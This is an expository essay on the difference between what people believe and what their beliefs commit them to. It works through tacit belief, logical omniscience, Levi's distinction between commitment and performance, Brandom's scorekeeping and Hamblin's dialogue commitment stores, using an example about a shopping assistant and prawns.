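# What People Believe and What They Are Committed To: Tacit, Dispositional and Entailed Commitments

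## Believing something and being committed to it

A person's beliefs commit them to claims they have never thought about. Someone who believes that all whales are mammals, and that the animal in the bay is a whale, has in a sense already settled whether that animal is a mammal, even if they never consider the question. A doxastic commitment (from the Greek *doxa*, opinion) is whatever a person is rationally bound to believe, given what they already believe. Philosophers of mind ask what it takes to hold a belief, while logicians and epistemologists ask what follows from a person's beliefs and whether the person has to accept it. The difference between belief and commitment also matters in practice, because anyone who tries to act on another person's values must decide whether to go by what that person thinks now or by what their thinking implies.

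Take Ana, who believes three things:

1. It is wrong to pay for the suffering of any creature that can feel.
2. Prawns can feel.
3. Buying farmed prawns pays for their suffering.

She has never put the three together, and she orders prawns every Friday. Suppose she asks an assistant, either a person or a piece of software, to do her weekly shop and buy whatever fits her values. Should the assistant buy prawns?

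### What Ana says and what she does

The assistant could begin with what Ana avows, meaning what she sincerely states as her own view. She avows all three beliefs, but none of them is about Friday's order, so her avowals alone don't settle what to do about the basket.

It could also ask her. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, makes this test precise. A person endorses a sentence if, when asked whether they think it is true, they choose "yes" over "no" and "not sure". Ana endorses each of her three beliefs, but nobody has yet asked her whether it is wrong to buy farmed prawns. If she answers "not sure", she is what Parikh calls incomplete, because she fails to endorse a sentence that follows from others she endorses. If she answers "no", she is incoherent, because she denies something that follows from what she endorses. Her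 answer may well depend on when she is asked. She could answer differently on her way to the freezer, thinking about dinner, than five minutes after a conversation about animal pain.

Her conduct seems to favour prawns. But it is hard to infer belief from conduct, because people's choices depend on what they want as well as what they think. In Parikh's example, taking an umbrella shows that a person believes it is raining only if that person would rather stay dry. The Friday order could equally come from a settled view that buying prawns is fine or from liking prawns and having no view about whether to buy them.

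The order doesn't show that Ana's avowals are insincere either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists several dispositions that philosophers have taken as marks of believing something: assenting to it, being surprised if it turns out false, relying on it in one's plans, and assenting to a further claim when someone points out that the belief implies it. Ana would be surprised if a biologist told her that prawns feel nothing, which is decent evidence that she holds the second belief, regardless of what she eats on Fridays. The last disposition hasn't been tested, because no one has ever pointed the implication out to her.

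### Kinds of belief

A belief is *occurrent* while the person is consciously thinking it. When Ana reads about prawn nervous systems and thinks "so they do feel", her second belief is occurrent. For the rest of the week it is *dispositional*: she still holds it, and it would show in what she says, infers and does if the occasion arose. "Standing belief", the term the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science prefers, means the same thing. Nearly everything a person believes is dispositional at any given moment. This helps to explain how Ana can miss something so easy to notice, since her three beliefs may never have been occurrent together.

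A belief is *explicit* if its content is stored or represented in the mind, as a remembered fact is. Ana's three beliefs are explicit. A *tacit* belief is one a person is said to hold without ever having thought of it or stored it. For example, it is natural to say that someone who has learned that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on, though no one stores the whole list.

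Ana's three beliefs are about farmed prawns in general. To apply them to Friday's packet, she needs a fourth premise, that the prawns in it were farmed. Suppose she knows that her shop sells only farmed prawns but has never thought about this packet. She believes the fourth premise tacitly, since she would immediately say the prawns were farmed if asked. An assistant that counted only her explicit beliefs could not connect her ethical beliefs to the packet.

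A common test for tacit belief is whether the person could quickly derive the content from something they believe explicitly, though quickness comes in degrees, so the test has no sharp cutoff. By that test, Ana might already believe that buying farmed prawns is wrong, since she could derive it in a few seconds. Yet she shows no sign of believing it, and if the thought would come as an unpleasant surprise, it is odd to say that she believed it all along. She may have only a *disposition to believe* it, a readiness to form the belief when she considers the question.

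Some philosophers use "dispositional" for what this report calls "tacit". Many writers also use "implicit belief" for tacit belief, but social psychologists use it for attitudes, often racist or sexist ones, that conflict with what a person consciously endorses and that show up in indirect measures such as reaction times. The example of Ana and the prawns doesn't involve attitudes of that kind.

The definitions also reflect a deeper disagreement about what belief is. The contrast between explicit and tacit belief fits most easily with representationalism, the view that believing something is, at least in central cases, having a mental representation of it that plays the right role in thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of this view. Dispositionalists reject it and hold that believing something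 is having the right pattern of actual and potential behaviour (many would add private reactions such as felt surprise). For them, what is stored in the head matters only because it supports that pattern. A representationalist can treat Ana's shopping as evidence about whether she has some further belief, whereas a dispositionalist will treat it as part of what her believing or not believing consists in, and may well conclude that on the question of buying prawns she is somewhere in between.

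### Entailment, closure and logical omniscience

Both camps can agree about which sentences entail which others. A set of sentences *entails* another sentence when, by logic alone, they cannot all be true while it is false. Ana's three beliefs entail that it is wrong to buy farmed prawns. This relation holds between the contents of her beliefs, whether or not anyone has noticed it. If Ana has not acknowledged the conclusion, it is an *entailed commitment* of hers.

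Logicians write $\mathrm{Cn}(A)$ for the set of everything that follows logically from a set of sentences $A$. A set $K$ is *deductively closed* when it already contains everything that follows from it:

$$K = \mathrm{Cn}(K).$$

The set of Ana's three beliefs is not closed, because it lacks the conclusion about buying prawns. Closing it would add that conclusion along with many useless ones. For example, her second belief entails both "prawns can feel or Lisbon is in Peru" and "prawns can feel or Lisbon is in Chile". Closing the set would also add every logical truth, however long, since a logical truth follows from anything.

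An agent whose beliefs are closed in this way is *logically omniscient*. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026), which traces the problem to Jaakko Hintikka's work of 1962, describes it in terms of knowledge, as knowing all the consequences of anything one knows. A logically omniscient Ana could still be wrong about prawns and ignorant of geography, but she would draw every conclusion that follows from her beliefs. Formal theories often assume logical omniscience. Most models of belief change represent a person by a closed set of sentences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes as an idealization that is unrealistic but useful because it simplifies the logic.

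No human being believes everything that follows from their beliefs, first because even one belief has infinitely many consequences and a mind is finite. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, adds that it would be irrational even to try to store as many of these consequences as possible, since that would waste time and leave no room for anything else. Tacit belief partly eases the problem, because a tacit belief doesn't have to be stored. Harman accepts that people believe that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, that 10,002 + 1 = 10,003, and so on, without having to store any of these sums.

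That reply works only where the consequence is obvious, and many consequences are not. Mathematicians had long accepted axioms that entail the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers, but for 167 years none of them could derive it. Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, released a proof in November 2026. It runs to 17 million lines of computer-checked code, and according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages. However broadly we define "tacit", mathematicians did not tacitly believe the hypothesis just because it followed from their axioms.

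People also miss consequences that are few and easy to work out. Parikh repeats a puzzle from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's Nobel lecture: a bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so how much is the ball? The answer is five cents. Half of 93 Princeton students got it wrong, and so did 56% of 293 students at the University of Michigan, although the question contained everything they needed. Ana's lapse is the same ordinary kind.

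### A norm and a state of mind

So Ana is committed to the view that buying farmed prawns is wrong, though she may well not believe it. This is consistent because "believes" describes a state of mind, while "committed" states a norm that the state of mind can fail to meet.

Philosophers draw the same contrast in their accounts of belief. Many functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, hold that reflecting on two beliefs from which a third claim plainly follows typically *causes* a person to believe the third. Zangwill holds that someone who believes the first two *should* believe the third, and that this is part of the essence of belief. The functionalist generalization describes what usually happens when people reflect, so it doesn't apply to Ana until she does, whereas Zangwill's norm applies to her now. Isaac Levi, the philosopher who did most to bring the distinction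 into the theory of belief change, holds in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?* (1999) that a person who falls short of a commitment through poor memory or limited powers of calculation still has it, as an obligation to improve.

The two kinds of claim also need different evidence. We can find out whether Ana believes that buying prawns is wrong by questioning her, watching her, or studying how her mind works. To find out whether she is committed to it, we need to know what she already believes and work out whether it follows. Two people with the same beliefs have the same entailed commitments, though the quicker thinker will fulfil more of them.

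A person can be committed to a claim without having good reason to believe it. John Broome's argument, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*, illustrates the difference. Every claim entails itself, so if people ought to believe whatever their beliefs entail, they ought to believe everything they already believe, including what they picked up carelessly, which cannot be right. If Ana got her second belief from an unreliable website, the conclusion she draws from it will be no more reliable than the website.

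### Two ways out for Ana

Suppose a friend shows Ana her three beliefs together and she sees what follows. She can accept the conclusion and stop buying prawns, but Harman argues through much of his paper that logic does not require this of her. Logical rules are about which sentences imply which others, and they do not mention belief. He describes reasoning as a procedure for changing one's view, which involves dropping beliefs as well as adding them. Someone who finds that their beliefs imply something they cannot accept may do better to drop one of those beliefs.

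Ana could revise any of the three beliefs. She might decide that her principle was too broad and that she objects only to paying for severe or prolonged suffering. She might re-examine the evidence on prawns and find it weaker than she had thought. Or she might learn that some farms cause their prawns no suffering, and give up the third belief in its general form.

The logic of belief change gives a tidy description of her position. Take the set of her three beliefs and look for the largest subsets that no longer entail the conclusion. There are exactly three, and each leaves out one belief:

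$$\{1,2\}, \quad \{1,3\}, \quad \{2,3\}.$$

Logicians call these subsets *remainders*. To choose among them, the formal theory needs a selection function, which picks out the beliefs most worth keeping. Entailment does not supply this function, but it does mean that Ana has the commitment as long as she keeps all three beliefs. If she gives one up, the commitment lapses unless her other beliefs entail it.

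Her three beliefs are consistent, so she has no contradiction to resolve. She would have one only if she also believed that there is nothing wrong with buying farmed prawns, and her Friday order is weak evidence that she believes this. She might even accept the conclusion and keep ordering them, in which case her beliefs would still be consistent, but she would be acting against her own judgment.

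### What she would want on reflection

The assistant still has to fill the basket, and one proposal is that it should choose what Ana would want if she had thought the matter through. This is an example of an *idealization procedure*, a rule that defines a person's values as what they would want after specified improvements, such as more information or better reasoning.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004), who writes on AI safety, imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would do what he asked but would not help him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and were improved in some other ways. He called this coherent extrapolated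 volition, or CEV.

Fred lacks a fact, and only one box has a diamond in it. Ana may have all the facts she needs but hasn't spent a few minutes thinking about them. Yudkowsky's phrase "thought faster" covers her case, since he uses it for what a person would see after an extra week on a problem. If Ana still holds all three beliefs after that week, and her wants follow her judgment, the assistant should leave the prawns out. If she decides that her principle went too far, it may be right to put them in. The three beliefs she holds now are compatible with either answer, so the assistant would have to predict how she would revise her view.

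## Levi: full belief as an undertaking

Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, wanted to say when people are justified in changing their minds. Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, describes an objection that threatened this project. Many philosophers, including W. V. Quine, have thought of a belief as a disposition to speak and act in certain ways, produced in us by the world acting on our senses. If that is all a belief is, people don't control their beliefs, and it makes little sense to ask them to justify a change. Levi answered by separating what a person undertakes to believe from how well they carry it out. The undertaking is the commitment, which Olsson compares to a promise, and the carrying out is the performance. People can decide what to undertake, so we can fairly ask for their reasons.

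### Jones, Bill, Joe and Sue

The theory is about *full belief*, which is stronger than thinking something very likely. Someone who fully believes a claim no longer considers it a serious possibility that the claim is false. Levi distinguishes this even from giving a claim a probability of 1. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The probability that the tossing will end is 1, yet the coin could in principle land tails forever. A person can therefore give "the tossing will end" a probability of 1 without fully believing it.

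In Levi's main example, Jones fully believes that Bill is the father of Joe. If someone asked him whether Bill is Joe's father, he would say yes, and if he were inviting all of Bill's children to a party, he would invite Joe. There are three senses in which Jones "believes" this:

1. He has a commitment, which obliges him to have the dispositions that go with the belief.
2. He has some of those dispositions, and so at least partly fulfils the commitment.
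3. He has manifested some of them, for example by answering the question or by thinking to himself that Bill is Joe's father.

Performance covers both the dispositions and their manifestations. The philosophers Quine represents would recognize those two, but the commitment is Levi's addition.

The addition matters when Jones learns something new. He hears that Joe is married to Sue, and he now has everything he needs to conclude that Bill is Sue's father-in-law (assuming he knows what a father-in-law is). Levi holds that Jones is committed to this conclusion as soon as he accepts the news, even if he hasn't worked it out and would look blank if someone mentioned Sue's father-in-law. Later he does work it out. For the claim that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, his position changes as follows:

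| | Committed to it | Disposed to say it and act on it | Has manifested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before he hears of the marriage | No | No | No |
| After he hears, before he works it out | Yes | No | No |
| After he works it out | Yes | Yes | Yes, if only in thought |

On Levi's account, Jones commits himself to the view about Bill and Sue when he gets the news, and his later reasoning brings his dispositions into line with that commitment. If we described him only by his dispositions, we would say that he changed his mind when he did the reasoning.

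### Why the set is closed

Levi represents a person's state of full belief by a deductively closed set of sentences, $K$. This set lists what Jones, for example, is committed to. It would be absurd as a description of what is in Jones's head, since no one is logically omniscient. But Levi's definition of serious possibility makes it hard to see how the list of commitments could fail to be closed. A claim is seriously possible for Jones if and only if it is consistent with $K$. If a sentence $h$ follows from $K$, its negation is inconsistent with $K$, so it is not seriously possible for Jones that $h$ is false. Ruling out that possibility is just what full belief in $h$ requires, so Jones is committed to $h$, and $h$ belongs in $K$.

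This reading has spread well beyond Levi's own work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it to explain the closed "belief sets" used throughout the formal theory of belief change. Some logicians, however, prefer to start from belief bases, which need not be closed.

The formalism also shows why working out a consequence leaves commitments alone. Write $m$ for "Joe is married to Sue" and $l$ for "Bill is Sue's father-in-law". When Jones accepts $m$, his commitments expand to everything that follows from $K$ and $m$ together:

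$$K + m = \mathrm{Cn}(K \cup \{m\}).$$

This new set already contains $l$. So when Jones later works out $l$ and we add it, nothing happens:

$$(K + m) + l = \mathrm{Cn}\big((K + m) \cup \{l\}\big) = K + m.$$

The set of sentences $K$ only represents what Jones is committed to. Levi warns that no single language is likely to express every idea a person could draw on, so $K$ may leave out some of Jones's commitments. He also applies commitment to more than full belief. A person has a commitment about how to set their probabilities given what they fully believe, which they can keep or fail to keep, and he would treat value judgments in the same way.

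### An equilibrium that nobody reaches

Levi says that a person who fulfilled all their commitments would be in *doxastic equilibrium*, and he compares changes of belief to changes of equilibrium in thermodynamics and economics. In the method called comparative statics, for example, an economist can compare what a shopper would settle on buying before and after a price rise without describing how the shopper gets from one choice to the other. Levi's theory similarly compares Jones's commitments before and after he heard of the marriage. It does not describe the reasoning that would take Jones from the old equilibrium to the new one, or even assume that he reaches it.

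The comparison is limited because a gas in a sealed box will settle into equilibrium if left alone, whereas Jones, if left alone, may never think about Sue's father-in-law. This is one reason to side with Levi against Brian Ellis and Peter Gärdenfors, two other theorists of belief who were inclined to use doxastic equilibrium to explain how people think. Levi thinks it explains this very poorly, because nobody is ever fully in equilibrium. He uses it instead as a standard by which people can see what they need to improve.

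Levi says that people can fall short of their commitments because of poor memory, limited powers of calculation or emotional disturbance. Jones might forget the wedding, or never put the two facts together, or avoid all thought of Sue's new family because he was once in love with her. In each case, Levi holds that Jones is still obliged to fulfil the commitment when the occasion calls for it and, if he can't, to look for ways to become better able to.

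If Jones has completely forgotten the wedding, nothing he would now say or do shows that he ever accepted it. Yet if forgetting is a failure of performance, he is still committed to the marriage and to what follows from it, much as a person who forgets a promise is still bound by it. In that case, we couldn't work out his commitments from a complete record of his present dispositions alone. We would also need to know what he had taken on earlier and whether he had since given it up for a reason.

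### Inquiry and therapy

There are therefore two ways to improve Jones's beliefs. Hinzen, in *The mind we do not change*, reports that much of Levi's philosophy depends on a contrast between *inquiry*, which is used to decide whether to change a commitment, and *therapy*, which helps people recognize commitments they already have. Therapy here includes training and "prosthetic devices" as well as therapy in the usual sense. A course in logic would count, and presumably so would a notebook or a sketch of Bill's family tree.

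For Levi, inquiry requires people to justify only changes in what they fully believe. He takes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce the view that people don't have to justify to themselves what they already fully believe. Olsson illustrates this with an example from one of Levi's books. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, George W. Bush and his advisers presumably took it as settled that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. From their point of view there was no serious possibility that he had none, so further inspections had no point. They still had to justify the belief to the public and the United Nations. They later gave it up, a change of commitment that can be well or badly justified. For Levi, a person can be certain of something now and still have good reason to abandon it later.

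Adding a belief also needs justification. When Jones accepts that Joe is married to Sue, he risks accepting something false, and on Levi's view the information must be valuable enough to justify that risk. When he then concludes that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, he takes no further risk from his own point of view, because he has already ruled out every possibility in which the conclusion is false. He can reach it by thinking clearly, without new evidence about Bill, Joe or Sue.

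The friend who sets Ana's three beliefs about prawns side by side offers her therapy in this sense. A biologist who brings her new evidence about whether prawns can feel contributes to an inquiry. In practice the two overlap, since Ana may dislike the conclusion so much that she starts to question her principle. Seeing the consequence doesn't change her commitments, but it gives her a reason to consider changing them.

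The contrast looks stranger when the reasoning is hard. If the axioms mathematicians fully believe entail the Riemann hypothesis, then for Levi they are already committed to the hypothesis. A proof would count as an improvement in their performance, of the same general kind as Jones thinking of Sue's father-in-law, though few people would call the long search for it therapy. The classification is consistent, but it treats much of what we normally call finding things out as mere performance.

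### Does undertaking a belief help anyone to believe it?

Olsson doubts that the distinction answers the objection it was meant to answer. Even if Jones can decide what to be committed to, as he can decide what to promise, this matters to his actual thinking only if undertaking to believe something makes him more likely to believe it. Otherwise, a theory of how to change commitments would be empty, because it would have no bearing on anyone's real inquiries. Quine and those who agree with him would deny that deciding to believe has any such effect, so Levi's reply to them assumes part of what they dispute. Olsson grants, however, that the distinction makes good sense to anyone who already thinks such decisions have some effect.

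Levi accepts that commitment and performance have to be connected. Hinzen quotes him as saying, in an echo of Kant, that commitment without performance is "empty" and performance without commitment is "blind". We can see someone as having commitments only if we can see them as trying to live up to them. But Levi lacks an argument that would move an opponent who thinks the senses are sufficient on their own.

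Jones is more likely to conclude that Bill is Sue's father-in-law once he has accepted the news of the marriage, but this doesn't help, because Quine could say that hearing the news changed Jones's dispositions and that these later produced another. The disputed cases are those in which a person decides to treat a question as settled. A detective who decides that the butler is innocent, for example, may stop looking into the butler's movements and start planning around other suspects. Such cases seem common enough to make the link plausible, although its strength is a question for psychology.

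Olsson's objection also weakens the claim that people can choose their commitments more than the claim that they ought to see what follows from them. If Jones was standing in the church when Joe got married, he may have had no choice about believing that Joe is married. He would still have missed something that follows from what he believes, and it would still make sense to say that he ought to see it.

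### Explaining how people think

Hinzen complains that Levi tells us how people should think but not how they do think. On Levi's view, the principles of rationality are false as descriptions of human beings, so they cannot explain human behaviour. We can study how far Jones falls short of his commitments, but the empirical study of the mind then becomes, in Hinzen's words, "the clinical study of its rational deficiency". There would also be nothing specifically human to study, since Levi applies the same principles to governments and other institutions.

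Hinzen proposes to replace commitment with *competence*, a term he takes from linguistics. The rules of English grammar put no limit on the length of a sentence, but nobody can follow one with a thousand nested clauses, because memory is limited. Linguists still treat the rules as describing a real system in the mind, rather than as false or as mere ideals we ought to live up to. That system works together with memory and attention to produce what people actually say. Hinzen suggests treating our capacity for reasoning in the same way. On this view, Jones has a capacity to draw conclusions about family relationships, but something else in his mind kept him from using it on this occasion.

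This would explain why Jones gets the answer so easily when someone asks, which Levi's theory is not meant to explain. It may also be a better account of some of what people know. As Hinzen points out, young children learn their language without anything like a well-conducted inquiry, and it would be odd to describe them as undertaking commitments about grammar.

But competence doesn't replace commitment. Suppose psychologists found that people have no reliable capacity for some simple kind of inference and regularly draw the wrong conclusion. A description of their competence would include the error, but their premises would still entail the right conclusion, and they ought to have drawn it. Saying so requires a standard that doesn't depend on how the mind works, and Levi's closed set provides one. Hinzen ends more modestly than he begins, asking for recommendations about inquiry to be paired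 with a study of the mind. Levi could agree, since he leaves open how people's minds enable them to fulfil their commitments.

### Trimming the standard

Another response to human limits would be to lower the standard, for instance by saying that people are committed only to what they could work out in a minute. Levi argues against this, and Hinzen quotes and accepts the argument. Jones can usually make a simple inference in a minute, but perhaps not in the middle of a divorce or after two nights without sleep. If the standard has to fit what people can do, we must lower it again for those occasions. However low we set it, some situation will be too complicated or stressful for someone to meet it, so we would have to keep lowering it until nothing of interest was left.

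The argument about evisceration is too quick as it stands. We could settle on a standard that most people can meet most of the time, and accept that someone in the middle of a divorce will sometimes fall below it. That standard would still require a lot, but we would need a reason to stop there and not somewhere else. *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, a paper defending the study of perfectly rational belief, argues that any such stopping point depends on convention and on the context in which we are speaking. A minute is no more natural a limit than an hour, and a limit suited to a classroom may not suit a court. This gives Levi a stronger argument. Lower standards can be useful, but a person's premises determine only what follows from them, not which of those standards applies.

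### A duty nobody can discharge

Levi's standard is still one that no human being could meet. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", so that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes two main responses to our cognitive limits: dismissing them as irrelevant to how we ought to think, or accommodating them. Levi does something of both. In *Rationality and commitment*, Levi (2012) compares beliefs and value judgments to religious vows, which often create obligations that "only an angel could fulfil". He keeps the angel's standard, but he denies that people are obliged to obey the principles of rationality to the letter. He asks them to fulfil their commitments as occasions arise and to work on their ability to do so.

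Vows and promises may seem a poor model here, because we would probably say that a promise to be in both Lisbon and Lima at noon today is void and should not have been made. Jones is more like someone who owes more money than they can pay. They still owe the full amount, which gives them a reason to pay what they can and find the rest.

*Why Ideal Epistemology?* explains more generally how both duties can hold at once. Suppose Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock, but it is now 5:40 and she is an hour away. Then she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. The two "ought" statements are compatible because "ought" picks out the best of the possibilities that remain open, and only the second statement treats Kerry's lateness as fixed. Similarly, if we treat none of Jones's mental limits as fixed, he ought to believe everything in $K$. If we treat them as fixed, he ought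 to do the best he can with the mind he has. The paper argues that both judgments are based on the same ranking of his possible states of belief and differ only in which states count as open to him.

The paper also cautions that getting closer to the ideal is not always an improvement. Levi's duty to improve is consistent with this, because he asks people to fulfil their undertakings when the occasion calls for it. Jones can do that without ever thinking about most of $K$. For example, he needs to recognize that Bill is Sue's father-in-law when he is drawing up the seating plan for a family dinner. A duty to store as many consequences as possible would be foolish, and Harman's point about clutter would apply to it.

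This means that people can fulfill the duty, at least in part, but also that "committed" covers very different situations. Ana could see what follows from her beliefs about prawns in a few seconds, and if she keeps avoiding the thought, we can fairly criticize her for it. A mathematician in 1900 who accepted the usual axioms had no way of seeing that they entailed the Riemann hypothesis, and did nothing wrong by remaining unsure. In Levi's theory both have an unfulfilled commitment, and to decide whether either is at fault we also have to know what they were able to do.

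## Brandom: commitments that others can hold a speaker to

Levi's Jones can take on a commitment without telling anyone. Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) starts instead from assertion, which he treats as a public act. When Ana tells Marco that prawns can feel, she takes on a duty to defend the claim if he challenges it appropriately. For Brandom, that duty is her commitment, so other people can hold her to it. She also allows Marco to repeat the claim on her authority.

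### Keeping score

Skovgaard-Olsen (2015) explains in *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, the Preface Paradox, and Doxastic Commitments* that Brandom treats listeners as scorekeepers, who track what each speaker is committed to and which of those commitments the speaker is *entitled* to. A speaker is entitled to a claim if they have met the challenges to it so far, or if it is the kind of claim that needs no defence until someone finds a reason to doubt it.

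Suppose Marco asks Ana how she knows that prawns can feel, and she describes some good experiments. He treats her as entitled to the claim, and if a colleague later challenges him on it, he can refer the colleague to Ana. If she can cite only an unreliable website, he still counts her as committed to the claim but no longer as entitled to it, and he shouldn't pass it on. This fits Broome's point about carelessly formed beliefs, since Ana is still answerable for the claims that follow from her belief, although she isn't entitled to them.

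Brandom uses the same two statuses to say how claims bear on one another:

- An inference *preserves commitment* if anyone committed to the premises counts as committed to the conclusion. Deductive inferences are of this kind.
- An inference *preserves entitlement* if being entitled to the premises normally makes a person entitled to the conclusion. Inductive inferences, such as the one from dark clouds to rain, are of this kind.
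- Two claims are *incompatible* if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other.

Brandom presents commitment and entitlement as analogous to obligation and permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that this cannot be right and doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all. The analogy does look strained, because whatever is obligatory is usually understood to be permitted as well, yet Ana can easily be committed to a claim without being entitled to it. If Laurier's doubt is justified, calling Ana "committed" describes what follows from her claims, and we need a further argument to show that she ought to do anything about it.

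### Acknowledged and consequential commitments

Brandom calls the commitments a speaker is disposed to avow *acknowledged*, and the commitments that follow from these *consequential*, whether or not the speaker would avow them. In his example, someone who claims that Pittsburgh is west of Philadelphia is also committed to the claim that Philadelphia is east of Pittsburgh, even if they never think of it.

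That inference depends on what "west" and "east" mean. Replacing them with "richer" and "older" would keep the argument's form but make it a bad argument, so logic alone doesn't license the inference. Brandom calls such inferences *material*, and his consequential commitments therefore go beyond $\mathrm{Cn}(A)$, the set of logical consequences that Levi works with. Skovgaard-Olsen finds no place where Brandom discusses the logical consequences of a person's beliefs, but argues that Brandom's account covers them too, because deductive inferences preserve commitment.

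The justification for holding speakers to consequences they haven't noticed is that listeners use assertions as premises. Suppose someone says that Berlin is north of the village of Behrendorf and that Copenhagen is south of it. A listener who puts the two together will conclude that Berlin is north of Copenhagen, which is false. The listener can fairly object to the original claims on that ground, even if the speaker never compared the two capitals, because anyone who relied on both claims to plan a journey would go the wrong way.

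Brandom thinks the word "belief" is ambiguous between these two kinds of commitment. In one sense, people believe what they are prepared to avow. In another, as he puts it, "one believes, willy-nilly, the consequences of one's beliefs". So Ana probably doesn't believe in the first sense that it is wrong to buy farmed prawns, but she does in the second.

The diagnosis explains why people can argue about such a case without disagreeing on any fact about Ana. But its distinction differs from the one between explicit and tacit belief. The tacit belief that there are fewer than twelve planets, for example, counts as an acknowledged commitment, because anyone who knows that there are eight is disposed to avow it. Brandom also defines acknowledgment by what people would avow, which leaves open what to say when their conduct conflicts with it.

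A public score has one practical advantage over Levi's account. If Jones forgets the wedding, a friend he told about it can still remind him and hold him to what follows from what he said. Listeners have much less evidence of beliefs that Jones never voiced.

### Hamblin's commitment stores

Argumentation theorists, who study how people argue, had developed a more literal kind of scorekeeping. In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin described dialogue games in which each player has a *commitment store*, a list of statements that grows and shrinks as the players make moves. *Arresting Circles in Formal Dialogues* lists the rules of one such game. A player who states $S$ adds it to their own store and, under certain conditions, to the other player's. A player who replies "No commitment $S$" removes $S$ from their own store, unless it is an axiom of the game. A player who asks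 "Why $S$?" adds $S$ to the other player's store, unless it is already there or the other player denies or disclaims it.

Under the last rule, someone who starts explaining why they did something has accepted that they did it. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, discusses a classic trick question that relies on this, "Have you stopped cheating on your income tax returns?" The question is reasonable if the witness has already admitted to cheating. If she hasn't, she can insist that the questioner first ask whether she ever cheated. Whether the question is reasonable depends on what she has conceded, not on what she or the questioner privately believes.

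Hamblin's stores are not closed under logical consequence. If Ana states her three beliefs about prawns, her store contains only those three sentences, not the conclusion that follows from them. Marco can ask her about the conclusion, but she can answer "No commitment", and Walton points out that the rules of Hamblin's game allow her to give that answer to every question. Brandom's scorekeeper would add the conclusion to her score as soon as she made the three claims.

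The two records have different uses. A Hamblin store is finite and easy to check, and it gives Ana a chance to respond before anyone attributes a new claim to her. But it can't by itself show what her statements commit her to. A careful scorekeeper could record what Ana has said in a store and work out the consequences separately, when they matter.

How a statement got into the store also matters. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, separates assertions, which a speaker must defend if challenged, from mere concessions, which the other side may use as premises but the speaker need not defend. In his example, Peter says that the fine skating weather will hold, and Olga asks why. He asks her to agree that the almanac is right, and she does. It would be out of order for him to then ask her why she thinks so, because she only granted it. If Ana had merely granted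 that prawns can feel, to keep a conversation going, Marco could build an argument on it, but it would be a mistake to read its conclusion as her considered view.

### Dark-side commitments

Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe extended Hamblin's scheme in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). They divide a person's commitments into a light side, taken on openly in the dialogue, and a dark side, which others can only infer from the person's background and behaviour, including what the person has said elsewhere. People may not know what is on their own dark side. Krabbe says a good discussion can make participants more aware of these commitments, and calls this the *maieutic* effect, from the Greek for midwifery.

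Walton gives the example of Smith, who has often told his wife that family should come before work. During an important business negotiation, Smith hears that his young daughter is sick at day care and needs him. He argues that he should stay in the meeting. His wife objects that he doesn't practise what he preaches, and thinks his conduct suggests he is more committed to his job than to his family.

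A dark-side commitment of this sort differs from a consequential one. Smith's supposed preference for his job does not follow from anything he has said, and it conflicts with his speeches. His wife infers it because it would explain what he is doing, as a psychologist might infer an unspoken belief. But he may instead think that a grandparent can collect the child, or he may be failing to live up to a priority he really has.

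Walton's other example involves even less evidence of a commitment. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposed a greatly expanded national health-care system, and critics objected that real conservatives oppose government bureaucracy where private firms can provide a service. They inferred the Foundation's commitment from a general idea of what conservatives think. Defenders replied that there could be a "progressive conservatism" with room for compassion. Walton thinks the critics had enough evidence to require an answer, though the Foundation might have had a good one. *What Our Words Hide*, a 2014 chapter on presupposition, applies the notion of the dark side to what speakers take for granted, such as an unstated definition they rely on.

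The two notions can give Ana conflicting commitments. Her three beliefs commit her to the view that buying farmed prawns is wrong. Someone who reasoned about her as Smith's wife reasons about him would infer from her Friday orders a dark-side commitment to the view that prawns don't matter very much. The first commitment follows from what she believes, while the second is a guess about her psychology that she could help to confirm or refute. Both could be called "implicit commitments", so anyone who offers to act on Ana's has to say which kind they mean.

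This difference affects how freely she should be able to retract a commitment. In one of Walton's games, if a player says "No commitment $A$" when $A$ is on their dark side, $A$ moves at once to the light side, where the opponent may be able to use it before the player can retract it. The rule works in a game because the dark side is a definite list. Nobody has such a list for Smith, and his wife could be wrong. Krabbe suggests that people might be barred from retracting a dark-side commitment during the discussion that uncovered it. That makes some sense for a conviction the person really holds, since they can't stop holding it just by saying so. It would be a bad rule for consequential commitments, because it would stop Ana from reconsidering her three beliefs just when she sees what they imply.

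### Whose facts?

What a claim commits someone to depends on what we combine it with. Suppose Ana says, "The crackers in the blue packet are fine to buy." Marco has read the label and knows that they contain farmed prawns. He can report her remark in two ways:

- *De dicto* (roughly, "about what is said"): Ana says that the crackers in the blue packet are fine to buy.
- *De re* ("about the thing"): Ana says of some crackers made with farmed prawns that they are fine to buy.

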